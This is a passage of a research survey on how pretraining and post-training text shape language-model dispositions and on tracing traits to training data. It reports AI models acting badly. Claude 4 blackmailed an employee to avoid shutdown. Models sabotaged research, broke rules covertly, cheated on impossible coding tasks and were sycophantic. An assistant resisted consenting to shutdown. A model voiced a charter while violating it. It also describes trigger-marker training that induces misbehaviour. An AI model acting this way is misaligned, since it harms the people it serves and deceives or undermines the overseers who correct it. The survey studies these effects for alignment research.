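The pattern did not hold across seven tests in a chat setting. These included tests of whether the models followed OpenAI's published rules, deceived users in situations taken from real ChatGPT conversations, or blackmailed someone to avoid replacement. The positive and negative copies scored about the same on five of the seven. The positive copy did better on blackmail, but the negative copy did better on a test of concern for people's long-term wellbeing. When the models worked as agents, the three copies did not differ significantly on average in tests of covert rule-breaking and of cheating on impossible programming tasks.

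Both copies with extra documents also did at least as well as the third copy on every chat test. OpenAI suggests that the documents may help by making misbehaviour a more prominent subject, whether the AI in the story gives in to temptation or resists it. That might also explain why the small model with negative text ended up better than the unfiltered one. This explanation is a guess in both cases, and OpenAI says it has no good explanation for why the negative documents helped.

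### Why the two experiments disagree

The two teams disagree less than it seems, because on the same questions they found effects in the same direction. OpenAI then ran tests that were much less like the documents. Even the held-out questions in *Alignment Pretraining* have the same two-option format as the others, cover similar risks and were written by the same model. A model could learn that an AI in a safety dilemma picks the honest option without becoming more honest with a customer. This difference in the tests best explains the disagreement, because the effect shrank within a single OpenAI experiment as the tests became less like the documents.

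Reinforcement learning may also have contributed. The OpenAI models improved on every chat test except blackmail during this stage, although none of the training was about safety. Learning to work through problems carefully may change a model's behavior more than the documents did. The OpenAI models also reasoned before they answered, while the small models only picked the letter of an answer. Liu and colleagues found that reasoning removed most of the exaggeration in models' political preferences, so it might also weaken other habits that appear when models answer without reasoning.

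The amount of text is a less convincing explanation. OpenAI used 340 million tokens, and the small models showed lasting effects from about 500 million. But OpenAI's model had presumably seen far more other text, so the documents made up a smaller share of its training. The lack of safety training is even less likely to be the cause, because if safety training erases inherited traits, leaving it out should have helped preserve the difference between the positive and negative copies.

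### Claude and the blackmail test

Anthropic has blamed some of Claude's worst behaviour on text about AI. In one of its tests, an AI agent with access to a company's email learns that an employee who is about to have it shut down is having an affair. Claude 4 models sometimes threatened to expose the affair. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether later training had accidentally rewarded this kind of conduct or had failed to cover the situation, and settled mainly on the second explanation. Nearly all of Claude 4's training in good behaviour was ordinary chat without tools, so in this test the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. They think it treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and did what an AI in such a story would do, which it most likely learned from science fiction.

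Several results support the first part of this account. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as one would expect if safety training had specifically shaped the Claude character. Misbehaviour also fell during reinforcement learning, so that stage is unlikely to have caused it. When the researchers trained a base model on 14 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AIs, the resulting chatbot misbehaved less, although the stories were not about blackmail. Training on a larger set that also included documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

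The evidence about science fiction is much weaker. Good stories can improve a model's conduct even if bad stories didn't cause its bad conduct. Nobody has trained a Claude model without science fiction and repeated the test. The model could equally have learned from thrillers in which a human character uses a secret weapon, or from AI safety researchers' own essays about machines that resist shutdown. *Alignment Pretraining* doesn't settle this either, because its filter removed both fiction and non-fiction about AI.

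Kutasov and colleagues also tested whether the improvement lasts. They prepared several versions of a small Claude model, some with the documents and some without, and trained them all for harmlessness with reinforcement learning. The versions with the documents kept their advantage throughout. The rewards here favoured the same conduct as the documents, which may explain why the result seems to conflict with OpenAI's. The researchers say they would not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

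### When later examples contradict the text

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested what happens when later training does conflict with the documents. In their invented world, an AI assigns crews to trading ships, either by following a charter that shares work out fairly or by picking the cheapest crew. They trained GLM-4.5-Air (about 110 billion parameters) on 190 million tokens of documents about AIs that follow the charter. They then trained it on ordinary instruction data, followed by 8,192 worked examples in which the crew chosen under the charter was also the cheapest.

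When the researchers made following the charter conflict with choosing the cheapest crew, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. A copy trained on documents about profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. The worked examples were the same for both models, so the documents determined what each one learned from them.

The researchers then replaced 164 of the worked examples, or 2%, with cases in which the cheapest crew was chosen, contrary to the charter. After this change, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time. Similarly, with 2% contrary examples, the profit-trained model chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time, down from 92%.

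The 2% figure makes this result look more lopsided than it is. The other 8,028 examples fit both motives equally well, so they were not evidence for either, and all 164 that distinguished the motives supported the same one. A person might draw the same conclusion from far fewer cases. Still, the result is a serious problem for anyone who hopes that early training on good text will protect a model from flawed training later, since real training data surely contains some examples that reward the wrong thing.

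After the contrary examples, the model's statements barely changed. It could still recite the charter and still claimed to prefer rules to profit. In a separate experiment with reinforcement learning, a model sometimes quoted the charter in its reasoning and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. Anyone who tested these models with a questionnaire would have concluded that the trait had survived.

Reinforcement learning also weakened the effect, even though it included no contrary examples. With ordinary worked examples, the charter documents made a Gemma 4 model follow the charter 34 percentage points more often than a control model. When the researchers replaced the examples with reinforcement learning on the same kind of task, and the model answered without reasoning, the difference was only 8 points.

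Even when the text and the later examples agreed, the models extended a trait only to a limited degree beyond what the examples showed. The charter has seven clauses, and in one experiment the worked examples demonstrated only five. GLM followed the other two 53% of the time with the charter documents and 19% without them, compared with 37% and 26% for Gemma 3 27B. The researchers ran most conditions only once, and assigning ships is very different from showing hostility or kindness. But they chose an invented world because the models couldn't have picked up opinions about it from the web.

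Other results from 2026 are also mixed. According to Baines and colleagues, Cho and colleagues found that documents about an AI's principles helped in several settings, but that they helped less when the model had to resist active pressure.

### Drifting back after further tuning

A trait that post-training has suppressed might also return. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that models have a kind of elasticity, meaning that they resist moving away from their pretraining behaviour and return to it easily with further fine-tuning.

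Their argument treats a language model as a program for compressing text, since the better a model predicts a text, the fewer bits it takes to store. The model has limited capacity, which its datasets have to share. Suppose $D_1$ is the pretraining corpus, $D_2$ is the much smaller post-training data, and someone adds a little new text. The model's fit to both older datasets gets worse. If $\Delta_i$ is the increase in the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model and dataset $i$, Ji and colleagues derive that, roughly,

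$$|D_1|\,\Delta_1 \approx |D_2|\,\Delta_2.$$

The paper compares this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the stiffer spring less. Dataset size corresponds to stiffness. OLMo 3's smaller chat model was trained on about 120 times as much text in pretraining as in supervised fine-tuning. By this formula, training on new text would damage the model's fit to the fine-tuning dialogues about 120 times as much as its fit to the web text, give or take a constant factor.

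Ji and colleagues report that when they fine-tuned aligned models further, performance fell quickly and then levelled off near the pretraining behaviour. The effect was stronger in larger models and in those with more pretraining data. More thoroughly aligned models also reverted faster when trained in the opposite direction.

The theory has a large gap, however, because it treats all the data as one pool and ignores the order in which the model saw the text. In the experiments on text about AI, a small amount of text seen late in training had more effect than ten times as much spread throughout. A simpler explanation for why models drift back, which requires no law about dataset size, is that post-training makes small changes that further training easily disturbs.

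Both explanations predict that a trait from a small, late set of documents will be fragile. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, found this with compassion for animals. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 machine-written documents that portray concern for animals as part of competent work. The model scored 77% on their test of reasoning about animal welfare, compared with 40% for a version trained on questions and answers with similar content. After 5,000 examples of instruction tuning unrelated to animals, the advantage disappeared. The test has only 26 questions, and the documents contained far more text than the questions and answers, so the initial gap may come as much from quantity as from format. The loss of the advantage is more informative, because the later examples contained no arguments against compassion.

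Training on more documents can make a learned trait last longer. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), O'Brien, Young and colleagues trained a 120-billion-parameter model on 300 million tokens of documents about a made-up marker. The documents said that AIs may misbehave when the marker is in the prompt but behave normally otherwise. The researchers then trained the model on 200,000 ordinary conversations (about 258 million tokens) that never mentioned the marker, and after that on dangerous advice with the marker present. Without the marker, the model gave misaligned answers on 17% of tests unrelated to that advice, compared with 41% for a model given the same prompts but not the documents. What it had learned about the marker therefore survived the ordinary conversations. But the method did not work reliably on 30-billion- and 550-billion-parameter models from the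 same family, so model size alone doesn't make such lessons last.

*Alignment Pretraining* reports that, when the text was in the corpus from the start, the differences between its models also persisted through further fine-tuning on harmless material. If post-training only suppresses a trait, a company that fine-tunes a chatbot to write code or answer tax questions could bring the trait back without noticing.

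### Which traits last, and how to find out

A trait seems most likely to last when later training doesn't target it and the situation resembles the original text. Both conditions held for the choices in AI dilemmas and for the slant from Chinese state media, which survived instruction tuning better in English than in Chinese. Traits can also last when later training rewards them, as it did for Claude. A few hundred contrary examples can be enough to remove a trait from a model's behavior, though the model may still describe itself as having it.

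Almost all of this evidence concerns machine-written documents about AI, which researchers designed to teach one lesson thousands of times. Ordinary human temperament instead shows in the tone of billions of pages on every subject. It could be more durable, because it isn't tied to one kind of situation, or less durable, because nearly every dialogue in post-training demonstrates patience and courtesy and so trains the model away from it. The crossed-tuning study used ordinary corpora, but it measured reasoning errors, and its two base models differed in too many ways to identify the text as the cause.

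A better experiment would combine the two designs. Researchers could train models from scratch on two corpora with the same subjects and amount of text, differing only in how often people insult one another in forum threads. *Alignment Pretraining* puts the cost of one 6.9-billion-parameter model at about \$35,000, so three runs on each corpus would cost about \$210,000. Each of the six models could then go through three kinds of later training: mathematics and code only, dialogues that are always courteous, and the same dialogues with 2% rude replies. The researchers would measure how the models treat people in long arguments and shared tasks, including some unlike anything in the dialogues, then fine-tune the models on unrelated code and measure again.

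Models pretrained on a ruder and a more polite corpus can be compared after both are trained on the same courteous dialogues. If later training determines a model's traits, the two groups should then behave alike, even in unfamiliar situations. If the models from the ruder corpus are polite in chat but hostile elsewhere, this training changed their behavior only in the situations the dialogues covered. If those models become ruder again after training on code, while the others don't, the dialogues had suppressed the hostility without removing it.

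## Tracing a trait back to training documents

Training data attribution starts with a model's behavior and looks for the texts responsible, whereas experiments that alter the corpus start with texts and measure their effect on a model. Suppose a chatbot tells a user that it doesn't want to be shut down. A researcher could search the corpus for similar sentences, estimate which documents made that reply more probable, or ask which documents would have to be removed for a newly trained model to stop objecting. These methods can identify different documents. If a thousand pages contain nearly the same plea, a text search finds them all and each has made the reply slightly more probable, but removing any one of them probably wouldn't stop a newly trained model from objecting.

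*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty et al., 2026) expresses part of this distinction in symbols. Let $f(\theta)$ measure a trait in a model with parameters $\theta$. Training without document $z$ changes the trait by $f(\theta_{-z}) - f(\theta)$. Giving the document a small extra weight $\varepsilon$ changes it at the rate $\partial f/\partial\varepsilon$. These are different quantities, and the effect of replacing a whole class of documents is a third. Calculating the rate takes much less compute because it needs no retraining, so researchers may be tempted to treat it as the effect of removal.

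### Matching text

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that takes about 4.5 seconds per reply to search all of OLMo 2 32B Instruct's training data, which contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The search is fast because the index sorts every position in the corpus alphabetically by the text that follows it, so a phrase can be looked up like a word in a dictionary.

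For each position in the reply, OLMoTrace finds the longest run of tokens that occurs word for word in the corpus. It drops runs that lie inside longer ones, then multiplies the corpus frequencies of the tokens in each remaining run. It keeps the runs with the lowest products, which tend to be long and unusual. For a 400-token reply, it keeps 20 runs. It fetches up to ten documents for each run and ranks them all by how well their words fit the whole conversation.

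In one example, OLMo wrote a story in the style of Tolkien that included "I'm going on an adventure", and OLMoTrace found the phrase in fan fiction about hobbits. The fan fiction may have contributed, but the model could also have learned the phrase elsewhere or put the five common words together itself. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat a match as a cause of the output, or even as support for it. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) points out that OLMoTrace also merges overlapping matches, so a highlighted passage may not occur as a whole anywhere in the corpus.

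Matching also misses training documents when the model expresses what it learned from them in different words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. Longer passages broke up into short fragments that many files share, and the true source no longer ranked first. If a model learned contempt for the poor from a thousand newspaper columns and expressed it in different words, that contempt would presumably be at least as hard to trace.

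*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace to match moral judgements by OLMo 2 32B to its training text. Of the matched tokens, 86% were in the model's reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in the decision itself. The decision's share is small because a decision is only a few words long, but this makes a disposition hard to trace, since the decision is what shows it. Waight and colleagues had the same difficulty with Chinese state media. Matching showed that the text was in the corpus, but they needed a separate experiment to show that it could change a model's answers.

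### Influence functions

Influence functions, which come from the statistics of the 1970s, estimate how a model would change if one document had counted slightly more in training. Suppose training has found the parameters that minimise the average loss $\bar L(\theta)$ over all documents. Now add the loss on document $z$ with a small extra weight $\varepsilon$. At the new minimum the gradient is zero again:

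$$\nabla \bar L(\theta) + \varepsilon\,\nabla L(z,\theta) = 0.$$

Differentiating with respect to $\varepsilon$, at $\varepsilon = 0$, shows how the parameters move:

$$H\,\frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon} + \nabla L(z,\theta) = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta).$$

$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. Multiplying by the gradient of the loss on a test answer gives the effect on that answer:

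$$\frac{dL_{\text{test}}}{d\varepsilon} = -\,\nabla L_{\text{test}}^{\top}\, H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta).$$

For example, a model with two parameters might have a test gradient of (1, 0), a document gradient of (4, 1), and a Hessian with 2 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying the document gradient by the inverse Hessian divides its first number by 2 and its second by 1, which gives (2, 1). The parameters move in the opposite direction, (−2, −1). The dot product of this direction and the test gradient is −2, so giving the document an extra weight of 0.01 would lower the loss on the test answer by about 0.02 and make the answer about 2% more probable. Without the Hessian, the product would have been −4. The Hessian halves the effect because the loss on the other documents curves more steeply in the first direction, which limits movement that way.

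Removing one of $N$ documents corresponds to a weight of $-1/N$. With 1,000 documents, the formula would predict that removing this one raises the test loss by 0.002.

Most of the assumptions behind this formula fail for large models. The full Hessian of a 52-billion-parameter model would have about $2.7 \times 10^{21}$ entries, so researchers replace it with much smaller matrices for each layer, an approximation called EK-FAC. They need a gradient for every candidate document, which takes about as much compute as training on it, so they search only part of the corpus. Training also normally stops before the parameters reach a minimum. In practice, the formula estimates a small adjustment around the finished model and gives much less information about how training would have gone without the document.

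*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) was the first study to apply influence functions to models with as many as 52 billion parameters. In one test, a user asked an AI assistant to consent to being shut down, and it replied that it would prefer to continue existing and learning. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential passage was a scene in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, pleads with the crew to stay. Another influential passage, which didn't mention AI, was about a man close to death in a desert. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top passages were about Anglican bishops and Israeli coalition politics, and they shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the reply. Anthropic, where most of the team worked, called the increase in abstraction with model size perhaps the most striking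 trend across the four sizes tested.

In role-play answers generally, the most influential text showed or described similar behaviour, which Grosse and colleagues took as a sign that the models were imitating rather than planning. The result fits the learned-characters view, including the idea that an AI character can borrow from human ones, but it concerns only individual replies. The researchers considered only one kind of layer, and they traced a fine-tuned assistant's replies through the pretrained model, so the calculation could not attribute any influence to fine-tuning. Nobody retrained the model without the Hal scenes.

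### From one answer to a trait

A trait such as courtesy is harder to trace to training documents than a fact such as the date of the Seattle World's Fair. The date appears with particular names and numbers on a limited number of pages, while courtesy shows in the tone of pages on every subject. If a researcher traces one courteous answer about income tax, the answer's gradient reflects both the courtesy and the subject, so documents about tax may get the highest influence scores. Facts can be hard to trace too. Matlin and colleagues cite work in which influential documents supported an answer without stating the fact.

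Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replaced the single answer with a direction in the model's activations, such as a persona vector $v$. If $f_v(x)$ is the activation along that direction for a test input $x$, the influence of document $z$ becomes

$$-\,\nabla f_v(x)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta),$$

and a positive value means that giving the document more weight would strengthen the trait.

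They also tested two shortcuts that need no Hessian. The vector filter measures how far each training reply's activations point along $v$. The projection difference takes that measurement and subtracts the same measurement for the reply the model would have written anyway. This makes sense because a rude example teaches little to a model that is already that rude. Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds with the vector filter, 142 with the projection difference and 1,170 with the full method, not counting the time to prepare the Hessian.

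Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on mixtures of half harmless and half bad examples, such as dangerous medical advice, insecure code or mistakes in school mathematics. They ranked the examples by influence on traits such as "evil", removed the highest-ranked ones, and trained again. The trait score fell substantially in every setting, and Concept Influence worked better than ordinary influence functions. With insecure code, training on the full mixture gave an evil score of about 1 out of 100, while training on only the highest-ranked examples gave a score roughly ten times as high. The vector filter sometimes failed completely on the mathematics mistakes, whose text looks nothing like the trait.

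One answer was about violent revenge but also mentioned identity checks and speech laws. Ordinary influence functions pointed to training text about legal terms, tax relief and food, while Concept Influence pointed to text about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

These mixtures make the task easy because half the examples in each are deliberately bad. Kowal and colleagues also tried OpenAssistant, a collection of more than 10,000 human-written conversation trees, of which 2–3% is toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all the English text raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that the vector filter ranked safest also gave 67, but with an evil score of 0.8. The crudest method therefore did best on real human text, though there was very little evil to remove. Since the evil score rose with the amount of training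 data, some of the reduction may come from training on less data.

### Probes and persona features

Attribution can also start from a change between two versions of a model. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) compared OLMo 2 7B before and after preference optimisation. The later version complied with some harmful requests that the earlier one had refused, provided the request included a formatting instruction, such as a 50-word limit.

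Xiao and Aranguri collected 150 such prompts. For each prompt, they subtracted the activations for the old reply from those for the new one, and they used the average difference as their probe. They then calculated the same difference for each of the 378,000 training pairs, chosen reply minus rejected reply, and ranked the pairs by how closely these differences matched the probe's direction. The top-ranked pairs involved requests for crude or sexual comedy, often with detailed instructions on tone and format, where the chosen reply complied and the rejected one declined.

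Removing the top 30,000 pairs and retraining cut harmful replies by 63%, while swapping their chosen and rejected labels cut them by 78%. With 30,000 pairs, the probe did better than a gradient-based method or an AI judge, but it did not when the researchers removed the smallest number of pairs. It cost about \$30 to run, compared with \$320 and \$500 for the other two. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) also uses activations, for a similar reason. It describes parameter gradients as too noisy and too expensive.

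The work above concerns post-training, but Vetter and colleagues tried to trace persona features back to web text. They took one million pages from OLMo 3's corpus, spread evenly over 24 topics, and ranked them by how strongly they activated each of 23 features that can make a model misbehave. Blogs, opinion posts and fan pages about fictional characters filled the top ranks. The top pages for villain features were concentrated in a few topics. Those for sarcasm features were spread more widely, and for some features no topic accounted for more than 10% of the top pages, as one would expect of a tone people use on any subject.

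This is still closer to searching for similar text than to searching for causes, although it matches meaning instead of wording. Vetter and colleagues used four models whose developers have not published the training data, so nobody knows whether it included any of those pages. To prepare the pages for fine-tuning, GPT-4o-mini cleaned them up and another model wrote a matching prompt for each. Among the models the researchers then fine-tuned on them, the highest rate of misaligned answers was 4.6%, in a version of Gemma 3 27B that was incoherent 32% of the time.

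The rate in that model rose to 10.4% when GPT-4o-mini used the same pages only as inspiration for new dialogues, and fewer than 10% of answers were incoherent. Dialogues inspired by random pages gave 4.0%, so the subject matter of the pages has some effect. It is unclear whether the human-written text failed because of its format or because human prose is less uniform than a model's.

### A trait that no single example shows

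Goodfire found a fairly concentrated cause with its probe. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* applied the same technique to sycophancy in OLMo 3 7B without success. After preference optimisation, the model abandoned correct answers under pressure 32% of the time, up from 12%. Removing the 60,000 highest-ranked of about 260,000 preference pairs had little effect.

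Almost nothing in the pairs appeared to encourage sycophancy. Only 11 involved a user correcting a fact, and none of those showed a model giving up a correct answer. An AI judge rated 5.9% of the chosen replies and 6.4% of the rejected ones as agreeing with the user's position. When just one reply in a pair endorsed a user's false claim, it was the chosen reply only 10.6% of the time, so a reader would expect the pairs to make a model less sycophantic.

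The trained model's sycophancy depended on which models had written the replies in its training pairs. In about half the pairs, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 wrote the chosen reply and the 0.6-billion-parameter version wrote the rejected one. The larger model is sycophantic 22.5 times as often. Training on those pairs alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%. When the researchers reversed the labels, so that the small model's replies were preferred, the rate was 0.6%. Across all 15 pairings of reply-writing models they tried, the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in sycophancy among the trained models.

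The researchers therefore traced the trait to a pair of authors rather than to a set of documents. Goodfire's results suggest something similar, since its largest reduction, 84%, came from dropping everything written by four of the 20 contributing models. If human temperament reaches a model in the same way, a website or an author may be a better unit to trace than a page. That is a guess, because these authors were models with a consistent style and thousands of samples each, while most people who write on the web contribute far less text.

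Deleting examples is a poor way to remove a trait like this. About 75,000 randomly chosen pairs produced the full effect, so a developer could delete over 70% of the dataset and still get an equally sycophantic model.

The result also complicates a comparison by Yang and colleagues, who measured how strongly different datasets activate a model's sycophancy direction. They found that in two of three model families, preference data activated it about as much as fine-tuning dialogues did, and concluded that developers should examine the whole training pipeline. That advice is sound, but low average activation doesn't rule out a dataset as a source of sycophancy if the trait can pass through pairs that don't display it. Human preferences are also hard to interpret. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) graded three collections of them and found that the preferred replies were somewhat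 more validating on average, but there were many ties, and the margins were often largest where agreeing was appropriate.

### Do the scores predict what retraining does?

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tested influence functions directly. They fine-tuned four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and looked for the examples that most affected whether a model admits that a question has no answer. Then they deleted 2.5% of the examples or doubled their weight, and trained again in the same order. The effects were small and unstable, and sometimes the opposite of what was predicted.

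Their results on refusing harmful requests show that the predictions can be uninformative. OLMo 2 7B scored 0.792 on one test. Deleting the examples predicted to contribute most to refusal should have lowered the score, and deleting those predicted to contribute least should have raised it, but the score was 0.784 in both cases.

The influence scores still had some value. When Luo and colleagues kept the prompts of high-scoring examples but rewrote the replies to encourage or discourage the behaviour, the model's behaviour changed a lot. For unanswerable questions, it changed clearly more than when they rewrote random examples. For harmful requests, the difference was less consistent. Rewriting the replies in high-scoring refusal examples so that they complied lowered the model's score on one test to 0.334, but doing the same to random examples lowered it to 0.346. On another test the gap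 was wider, 0.416 against 0.631. Influence functions seem to be better at finding examples relevant to a behaviour than at predicting the effect of removing them. One likely reason is that a model that loses 2.5% of its training examples can usually learn the same thing from the rest.

Coalson and colleagues (2025), whose work Matlin and colleagues summarise, found something similar in pretraining. They trained a 160-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of web text and traced its toxic language to training documents. Removing the most influential 10% of documents cut toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half cut it by a third, but made the model 21% worse on a standard measure of text prediction. The document scores did not separate toxic passages from common function words and odd tokens in harmless pages. When the researchers instead picked out about 2% of individual tokens and penalised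 the model for learning them, toxicity fell by a factor of 4 to 10 in models of up to a billion parameters. Patience and condescension may not be traceable to particular words in the way toxic language is.

Some of the error comes from assuming the wrong optimiser. Another family of methods follows the training run step by step and estimates how one example's effect carries through all the later updates. Existing methods of this kind assume plain gradient descent, but nearly all language models are trained with AdamW, an optimiser that carries momentum from earlier steps and rescales each parameter's update. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared the estimates with what happened when an example was left out of the step where it appeared and the run was completed. For Llama 3.2 1B, the rank correlation between estimated and real effects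 was between 0.16 and 0.33, depending on the learning rate, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. Accounting for AdamW raised it to between 0.28 and 0.67. For GPT-2, the corrected figures were between 0.73 and 0.84.

Reinforcement learning adds further problems. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to answer the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT" by giving a bonus to some early replies that contained "QZXBT", so it was known which replies had taught the behaviour. Standard methods picked out those replies at more than four times the rate of chance. But ranking training steps by gradient size, without specifying any behaviour, did about as well, because both approaches were mostly detecting which steps had changed the model at all.

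Nautiyal then compared individual replies to the same prompt, controlling for fluency. Three runs with identical settings scored 0.49, 0.62 and 0.63, where 0.5 is chance. When he generated new replies from the second model, its score fell from 0.62 to 0.53. The gradients of the "QZXBT" tokens did carry a signal in all three runs, but a trait such as warmth has no such token.

Attribution at least requires less computation than it used to. Nautiyal's *Traceprop* (2026) records the necessary gradients during training, which adds 2.6% to the time needed to fine-tune a billion-parameter model. However, its attribution scores were no better than simple measures such as gradient size at finding deliberately planted or mislabelled examples.

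| Work | Text traced | Model size | Test by training again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | All stages | Up to 32 billion | None |
| Grosse and colleagues | Part of the pretraining corpus | 810 million to 52 billion | None |
| Coalson and colleagues | Pretraining | 160 million to 1 billion | Removed documents, penalised tokens |
| Vetter and colleagues | Web pages standing in for pretraining | 7 to 27 billion | Fine-tuned on the pages found |
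| Kowal and colleagues | Fine-tuning | 7 to 8 billion | Removed or kept top examples |
| Luo and colleagues | Fine-tuning | 1 to 7 billion | Deleted, reweighted or rewrote examples |
| Goodfire | Preference pairs | 7 billion | Removed or relabelled pairs |
| *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* | Preference pairs | 7 to 8 billion | Removed pairs, changed their authors |
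| Deng and colleagues | Fine-tuning and continued pretraining | Up to 1 billion | Left out single examples |
| Nautiyal | Reinforcement learning | 1.5 billion | Removed replies, in a similar set-up |

Most of the tests by retraining concern post-training data, because repeating that stage of training is feasible for a laboratory. None of these researchers has traced a finished assistant's temperament to pages in its pretraining corpus and then confirmed the link by retraining without those pages. Better formulas for estimating a page's influence may not be enough to make this possible. Deng and colleagues found that errors in these estimates accumulate over the training steps that follow an example. The estimates are therefore least reliable for pages used early in training, when the model's traits may be forming.

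## Removing, labelling, rewriting or adding text to change what is inherited

Attribution methods rarely identify the pages responsible for a trait, so developers who want to change what a model inherits usually act on whole classes of text. Suppose the corpus contains a forum thread in which the regulars insult a newcomer. A developer can delete the thread, label it as hostile, or have another model rewrite it as an article about bullying. The developer can also leave the thread unchanged, so that the model learns what hostility looks like, and suppress the model's hostility later.

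Most experiments on these options concern toxicity, which is rude, disrespectful or threatening language that can drive people out of a discussion. They are therefore more relevant to personality than experiments on political stance, although both swearing and contempt raise a toxicity score.

### Deleting toxic pages

For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre, Yauney and colleagues pretrained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters each on differently selected text. For the toxicity filters, they scored pages from 0 to 1 with Perspective, a classifier trained on human-rated forum comments, and deleted pages that scored above a chosen threshold. They then fine-tuned each model on the same question-answering tasks.

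| Pages deleted from C4 | Text left | Change in question answering |
|---|---|---|
| The least toxic (below 0.06) | 92% | +1.7% |
| Above 0.95 | 98% | +0.2% |
| Above 0.9 | 95% | −0.7% |
| Above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2% |
| Above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0% |
| Above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7% |

Heavier toxicity filtering made the models write less toxic text but also made them worse at recognising toxicity. The models trained on a corpus with the least toxic pages removed were best at recognising it. Longpre and colleagues say question answering may have got worse simply because the models had less text to train on. That can't be the whole explanation, because a quality filter that left only 46% of C4 improved the scores slightly.

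Quality filters also made the models' output more toxic. Books may be part of the reason, since they scored high on both quality and toxicity. Removing books from the Pile, where they make up about 7% of the text, reduced toxic output more than removing any other source except general web crawls. A well-written novel can be full of cruelty, and a toxicity filter doesn't distinguish a character's speech from a forum post that uses the same words.

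Making a language model less toxic can also harm people who write nothing toxic. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) made GPT-2 less toxic in four ways, including further training on harmless comments and using a classifier to steer its word choice. They then measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text. One method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English, and by 4.3 on harmless tweets with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". With another method at full strength, perplexity was almost 400 times as high on African American English as on White-aligned English, compared with about three times as high before detoxification.

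Xu and colleagues blame the labels used to train the classifiers. Annotators unfamiliar with African American English often mistake it for abuse, and a lot of real abuse mentions minorities, so classifiers learn to treat the dialect and the mentions as signs of abuse. None of the four methods filtered a pretraining corpus, but a filter trained on the same labels would presumably make the same mistakes. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) notes that critical studies have mostly examined particular datasets rather than filtering strategies, so it is hard to say how much of this damage a better filter would avoid.

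Deleting text seems to remove knowledge much more effectively than dispositions. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that removing text related to biological weapons left models ignorant of the subject, and that this ignorance resisted tampering. Filtering did not give similarly durable protection against toxicity or compliance with harmful requests. A likely reason is that a model can't guess a laboratory protocol it has never seen, but it can piece together contempt, which takes only ordinary words, from novels, news reports and quotations that the author condemns.

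### Labelling text instead of deleting it

*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) tested a way to let a model learn from toxic text without imitating it. The researchers trained small models (124 million parameters) on 3.32 billion tokens from the Pile. A classifier scored every sentence for toxicity, and the researchers put a marker meaning "good" or "bad" before it. The model learned to predict the text with its markers. To generate text, they prompted it with the "good" marker.

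A model trained on text marked "good" or "bad" learns the two kinds separately instead of as one mixture, and the developer then asks for only the good kind. Suppose 2% of sentences are hostile and the classifier that assigns the markers misses a tenth of those. About 0.2% of the sentences marked "good" are then hostile, so a model that copies them faithfully would be hostile a tenth as often as one trained without markers. Deleting the sentences marked "bad" would reduce hostility by the same amount, but the model would not learn the grammar, facts and understanding of people they contain.

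The average toxicity score of the models' text fell from 0.0141 to 0.0011. But Korbak and colleagues measured it with the same classifier that had assigned the markers, so hostility that the classifier missed in training would also go uncounted in the test. They repeated the experiment with personal information and badly formatted code. Filtering was the best or second-best method on all three tasks, but on the last two it did the most damage to general ability, which they estimated by comparing the models' output with GPT-3's. The markers also made the text less varied and the models worse at writing working code.

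A model trained normally on the first half of the data and with markers only on the second half ended up more toxic than one trained with markers throughout. Half the data is far more than developers usually use for post-training, so this is good evidence, at least for small models, that avoiding a behaviour is easier than removing it.

The labelled models remained vulnerable to deliberate attack. When another model searched for prompts that would provoke toxic replies, the replies were still becoming more toxic after ten rounds, though they stayed up to ten times less toxic than an ordinary model's. The labelled models also learned from the "bad" half of the corpus, so anyone who can insert the marker for that half can presumably get them to produce similar text.

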